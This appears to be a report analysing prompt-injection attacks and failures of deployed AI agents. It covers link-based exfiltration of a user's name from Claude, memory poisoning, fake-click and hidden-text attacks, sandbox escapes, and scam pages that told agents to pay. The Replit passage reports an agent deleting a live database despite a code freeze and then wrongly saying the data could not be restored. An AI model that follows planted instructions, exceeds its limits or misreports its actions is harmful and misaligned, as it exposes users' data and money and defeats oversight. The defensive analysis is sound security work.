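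*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. The user therefore had to make three decisions instead of the 720 that manual approval would have required.

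In tests with artificial cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent had overreached. It refused 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test included other kinds of attack, such as deleting or altering data, although Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the additional actions it missed too minor to refuse. They also found cases in which an attacker could mislead the reviewer, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. Auto-review never examines what happens inside the sandbox, so it wouldn't catch a harmful edit to the project itself.

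OpenAI says it also restricts Codex's network access when its own staff use it. It allows expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This reserves approval requests for cases where a person might know something the rules don't cover.

Microsoft has argued for a similar division, in which only high-impact or uncertain actions go to a person. It did so in a response to a US government consultation, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* summarises. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, offers two kinds of human check. The user can confirm an action, or the agent can hand control back so that a person can change the details before the action is carried out. In the mail assistant, the second kind would let a user who noticed a false appointment delete it and still send the rest of the schedule.

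## Attacks and failures in deployed applications

Deployed products connect a model to browsers, mail services and user accounts, and attackers often find gaps where these parts meet. A researcher's successful attack on a live product proves that such a gap existed on the day of the test, with the vendor's defences in place. It doesn't show how often criminals use the gap, because the researcher usually plays both attacker and victim.

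### A name spelled out in links

In July 2026, Ayush Paul published an attack on the ordinary Claude chat, which remembers facts from earlier conversations and can open web pages. Anthropic had written code to stop hostile pages from getting Claude to add those facts to a web address and open it. As Willison (2026) explains, Claude's `web_fetch` tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or its search tool had returned. The one exception was links on pages it had already fetched.

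Paul built a fake coffee shop website that used this exception, with instructions for Claude to identify its user by browsing an index of profiles letter by letter. Each link that Claude opened gave Paul's server one more letter. Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed the instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who opened the page in a browser would not have seen them.

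Anthropic responded by removing the tool's ability to follow links on fetched pages. In *The Read-Only Lie*, dyb objects that this closes one channel but leaves the underlying vulnerability. The objection is correct, because text on a page can still cause Claude to do something its user never asked for. But the restriction applies regardless of how the model interprets a page, so it is probably more dependable than training the model to recognise fake login pages. The drawback is that Claude can no longer follow legitimate links either.

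### Four July findings, one of them an injection

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) traces four other findings from that month to a single flaw. Only one was a prompt injection in the strict sense. Researchers sent emails to an inbox connected to an agent, and in more than half of cases the agent saved the attacker's instructions in its long-term memory without telling the user. According to CybersecAsia, the main target was OpenClaw.

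The second finding concerned Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act in the user's browser. Manifold Security found that any other extension able to run a script on Claude's website could fake a mouse click and start one of nine built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail or calendar. TechRadar explains that browsers mark fake clicks as untrusted, but Claude for Chrome didn't check the mark. By default the user still has to approve the task. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10, and 9.6 for users who had let Claude act without asking.

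In May, after an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed, Anthropic stopped other extensions from sending Claude their own prompts and limited them to the fixed tasks (The Hacker News, 2026). The fake clicks still worked on 7 July, eight versions later. According to OffSeq, a site that collects vulnerability reports, Anthropic had acknowledged the problem and was tracking it.

In the third case, researchers at the security company Semgrep spent less than £75 training a downloadable model on ten bad examples, which gave it a hidden flaw that no filter on incoming emails would detect.

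The fourth was a study by PromptArmor, another security company, which tracked 2,517 connectors for ChatGPT and Claude and found that 931 of them changed within six weeks. Dropbox's connector grew from eight tools to 24, including four that can destroy data. Users who approved the first version had approved a much less dangerous connector. Such changes weaken permission rules and one-time approvals even without an attack.

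### What vendors repaired

Vendors' fixes in other cases also differ in which vulnerabilities they close. Three disclosures concern ChatGPT: Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), Radware's *ZombieAgent*, and a later Check Point attack described in TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. Two more concern Claude, one from VPN Central's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data* and one from Cisco.

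| Demonstration | How it worked | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Check Point's first attack | One malicious prompt sent messages and files to the internet from the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code | Fixed it in February 2026 |
| ChatGPT, Radware | A hostile email took effect once the user asked for anything involving Gmail | Fixed it in December 2025 |
| ChatGPT, Check Point's second attack | A planted instruction made ChatGPT collect commands from an internal service that several accounts could reach, and return the user's email data the same way | Closed the path between accounts |
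| Claude, "Claudy Day" | Invisible instructions, a way out through Anthropic's file service and a misleading redirect | Fixed the invisible instructions first, with the rest still open at publication |
| Claude Code, Cisco | Poisoned memory affected every later project and session, even after a restart | Removed the capability from the system prompt |

"Claudy Day" is the only attack in the table for which the vendor clearly repaired the injection, and even that repair seems to have closed only one way of hiding text. It wouldn't make Claude ignore instructions that it can see. This is roughly what one would expect if nobody knows how to remove injection in general. A vendor can close a route in days or weeks, and the next researcher looks for another. Radware's attack came after an earlier fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) dates Radware's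 report to September 2025, so OpenAI's fix took about three months.

Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a security company's digest, also covers July's attacks on programming agents. In one, a web page with text one pixel high made Kiro, Amazon's programming tool, rewrite its own settings and start an attacker's tool server. Amazon has fixed this. The digest also lists seven escapes from the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The agents usually wrote files that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, rather than breaking through the sandbox itself. A sandbox permits this if the agent may write to a shared folder. In another attack on Cursor, a link padded a malicious command with blank space to push the harmful part outside the visible area of the confirmation window, so a user could read everything on the screen and still approve the command.

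### Half the attempts

Demonstrations rarely include a success rate, so readers can't tell a reliable attack from a lucky run. An exception is Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, in which Johann Rehberger repeated one attack on Claude's memory ten times. In every run, Claude first either detected a likely injection or questioned whether it should store the memories, but it still saved the false information in five of them.

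With only ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Even this rough figure matters to vendors trying to reproduce a bug report. If an attack works half the time, three attempts in a row will all fail one time in eight, and the vendor may close a valid report. Such a success rate also means that a model's stated suspicion is a poor safeguard unless something outside the model acts on it.

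Rehberger's later attack on Claude Code in auto mode began with a request to summarise a web page. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the model's refusal to run a program supplied by the page made the attack possible. A test that only checked whether the model refused to run that program would have counted the defence as successful.

### Instructions planted on the open web

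To help show whether criminals use these attacks, Google searched for injections in Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month, and published the results in April 2026. The researchers first looked for typical phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. This step alone was nearly useless because most matches came from articles about prompt injection. They then used Gemini to pick out text that was out of place on its page, and people checked the results.

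Most of the real injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away. One of the attempts to keep AI systems away led them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a small number of injections aimed at stealing data and several meant to delete all the files on a user's machine, which it considered unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

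Google doesn't give the number of malicious pages, so the 32% increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. The search also missed content that many applications read, because Common Crawl contains no email and almost no social media. Searching for typical phrases would not have found the EchoLeak email either, since it was written to avoid them. Google thinks attackers are experimenting, which seems right for public websites.

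Other companies have found signs of more organised work. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's results with those of the security company Forcepoint, which saw the same injection templates on several domains and suspects shared tools. Neither found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* also reports injections on live websites. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* lists systems that review advertisements among the possible targets. Advertisers whose adverts would fail review have a motive to attack these systems.

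Some ordinary companies also try to plant text in AI assistants' memory. Microsoft (2026) describes links that, with one click, open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, telling it to remember something. The prompt arrives as the user's own request although someone else wrote it, so a model trained to rank instructions by source would give it the same priority as the user's instructions. According to Automation Switch, Microsoft counted 50 such attempts by 31 companies in 14 industries over 60 days, but the count doesn't show how many assistants remembered anything.

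### The payment scam that Zscaler found

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, describes a website that posed as the documentation for a Python library and tried to trick programming agents into sending money. The attackers filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help would find it. In hidden text, they told the agent that an error message meant it lacked a licence key, and that it could buy one for $3. A second payment option sent about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed address and then displayed a fake key.

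Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, then tested it on the site in a sandbox with no real money. Four of 26 models paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On another site, which imitated the cryptocurrency service DeBank, hidden text described the site as the official one. GPT-5.4 treated it as official in one version of the test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in another. No model did when it also had access to the real site.

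The payments took place in Zscaler's own laboratory, although the company calls these results "measurable real-world impact". The websites are real and some models are vulnerable, but no agent outside the laboratory is known to have paid. The attacker's wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, as SC Media also reports. Even a payment of exactly the right size would be weak evidence that an agent had paid, because the page showed the same offer to human visitors.

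OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's post doesn't support that claim. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database would count this one as a theft.

### Counting within a vendor's own traffic

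Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, approaching 1% of the prompts it observed. That implies a share of roughly 0.2% in March. Check Point treats length as a sign of indirect injection because text planted in documents tends to be longer than what people type. Length is plausible but indirect evidence, and a change in Check Point's customers or detector could produce the same rise.

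A security company sees only the traffic that passes through its products. Its customers may attract more attacks than other companies, or may have bought protection because they had already been attacked. Check Point's earlier data, described in Rojas-Carulla's *What Early Attacks on AI Agents Tell Us About 2026*, comes partly from systems protected by the company's Guard product and partly from *Gandalf: Agent Breaker*, a game in which people try to manipulate agents. The players' tricks are useful for studying methods of attack, but they aren't evidence of what criminals do.

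The number of blocked prompts also doesn't measure how many thefts were prevented. Some of those prompts would have failed against the model anyway, and others may have been harmless. The count also excludes the prompts the detector missed, which matter most.

To establish a loss from prompt injection, an investigator would need to show that an agent read the planted text, that it acted because of the text, and that the action harmed someone. Google's scan and Check Point's counts establish none of these. Researchers' demonstrations, in which the researcher plays the victim, establish the first two. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence of malicious use of Check Point's first ChatGPT flaw, and EchoLeak had no known victims either.

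Successful thefts are probably underreported, so a lack of reports doesn't show that they are rare. A good injection leaves the user with a correct summary and no reason to look further, and a company that discovers one may have no duty to disclose it. Planted text is easy to find, which can lead to overcounting. These errors don't offset each other in a way that would allow an estimate of the true number.

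### Six thousand emails to one assistant

For most of these reports, nobody knows how many attempts failed. Hackmyclaw, Irarrázaval's public challenge to attack his email assistant, is useful because the number of attempts is known. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails to the assistant, Fiu, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and none of them got it to leak its file of secrets.

People posed as an administrator, claimed to be Fiu from the future, announced a compliance audit, and wrote in several languages. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. The 6,000 attempts were therefore not independent, so the rule of three's upper bound of one in 2,000 on the success rate is too low. If each of the 2,000 people counts as one trial, the bound is about one in 670.

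The set-up made attacks harder because most people got no feedback they could use to improve their next email. Irarrázaval had told Fiu not to reply, since answering everyone would have cost too much. Fiu was still able to reply, so an attacker could win by persuading it to. Irarrázaval considers a conversation of 20 emails more dangerous than 20 separate attempts.

After about 500 emails, Fiu noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. It first processed emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch led it to treat everything after them as suspect. Irarrázaval then gave each email a fresh context, which removed the effect within batches, though a note in memory could still have influenced later runs. Most email in a real mailbox is honest, so an assistant that receives a single hostile email gets no such warning from the messages before it.

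The experiment counted only the disclosure of a single secret as a success. An attack that made Fiu ignore an urgent message or store a false fact would not have appeared in the results. Fiu also had little useful work to do with the emails, so the experiment can't show how often the same caution would have spoiled an ordinary task. The experiment cost more than $500 in model use, or about eight cents per email, and Google suspended Fiu's account for three days because the traffic looked like fraud. A real attacker who needed thousands of attempts on one mailbox might also trigger a suspension.

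Irarrázaval became less worried about prompt injection, though he still wouldn't give an agent arbitrary permissions. That conclusion is fair given this evidence, but extending it to other tasks would be less fair, even with better models. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test with simulated office work, attacks had success rates of 2.4% on Gemini 4 Carbon, 10.0% on Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% on Grok 4.5. PromptArmor sells security services and based its attacks on ones its own team had discovered, so these rates are for strong attacks, not for typical email. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that attacks aimed at personal data succeeded against four of the seven AI browsers tested in July.

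### Replit's deleted database

Losses without an attacker are easier to document, because the user notices them and nobody is trying to hide them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's programming agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. By his account on X, the agent then ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it with the rollback function.

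Run-to-run variation partly explains the deletion. The agent had worked for days under similar instructions without deleting the database, and another run from the same context might have stopped to ask. But nobody has published such repeated runs, so the chance of a deletion that day could have been anywhere from one in ten thousand to nearly one. The agent's explanation was that it had panicked when a query came back empty, but a model generates such explanations the same way as any other text, so this one may have little to do with what caused the command.

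Variation between runs matters more when a product has many users. If one session in 10,000 ended with a deleted database, a developer's hundred test runs would probably all go well, but with enough customers, the failure would almost certainly happen to someone.

Replit's agent could destroy live data with a single bad command because the code freeze was only text in the model's context, and the agent held credentials that let it write to the production database. A deterministic agent with the same credentials could have made the same mistake. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion should never have been possible. The company's remedies were to separate development databases from live ones automatically and to add a mode for planning without changing code. Both work regardless of what the model outputs on a given run.

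*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes 290 reports of damaged files, so Lemkin's experience was not unique. The reports don't measure how common such damage is, because users who lost nothing had no reason to write one. The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was also unintended, and Willison calls it an accidental cyberattack by OpenAI. It resulted from a test of agents' hacking abilities, so it is weak evidence about assistants that do office work.

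### How companies build their agents

Companies may have avoided worse accidents partly by giving their agents little freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams about agents in use. It found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Most teams wrote instructions for existing models instead of training their own. Practitioners said reliability was their biggest difficulty, and they dealt with it largely through the design of the surrounding system, often with fixed workflows.

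An agent that stops after ten steps has fewer chances to drift from its task, and a person who reads its draft may notice an unexpected recipient. The survey evidence suggests that a typical production agent in 2025 was closer to a workflow than to the open-ended agents in many security tests. A low number of incidents would therefore not prove that models resist attack, since these agents could do little harm anyway. Survey respondents may also work for more careful companies than average.

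A survey from 2025 can't cover more recent changes in practice, such as products like Claude Code now letting a classifier approve most actions. At a conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, said that most organisations were deploying agents faster than they could govern them. He also described attacks in which a list of permitted commands helped the attacker, because the commands the agent needed were already approved, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026). Fogel's employer sells protection for AI systems, so he has an interest in the warning, but his point about permitted commands is consistent with what happened to Claude Cowork's list of permitted addresses.

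### Official views on a complete fix

Fogel also contributes to OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks. He called injection an unsolved architectural problem, but this was his own view, not a formal OWASP statement. OWASP ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list but is more cautious, saying it is unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists, given the role of chance in how models work.

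In December 2025, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection might never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection was. OpenAI made a similar statement that month, comparing the problem to scams and social engineering. In April 2026, Google's Adam Gavish took much the same view of the company's office products in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writing that this is not a problem one solves and then moves on from.

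These bodies agree about the outlook but give different reasons. The centre's argument depends on current models reading instructions and data as one text, so a new design that kept them apart would weaken it. OpenAI's comparison with scams would still apply, because people can easily tell a letter from their own thoughts and some still pay false invoices.

Both December statements also predate the results for Claude Opus 5, and neither depends on how often attacks succeed. A company that accepts that some injections will always work could still want to know whether to expect one success a year or one a day. It would need to know how many hostile texts its agents read, how many they followed, and which defences were on each time. Vendors have much of this information for their own products. The public reports from Google, Zscaler and Check Point give at most a partial count of the hostile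 texts that agents read.
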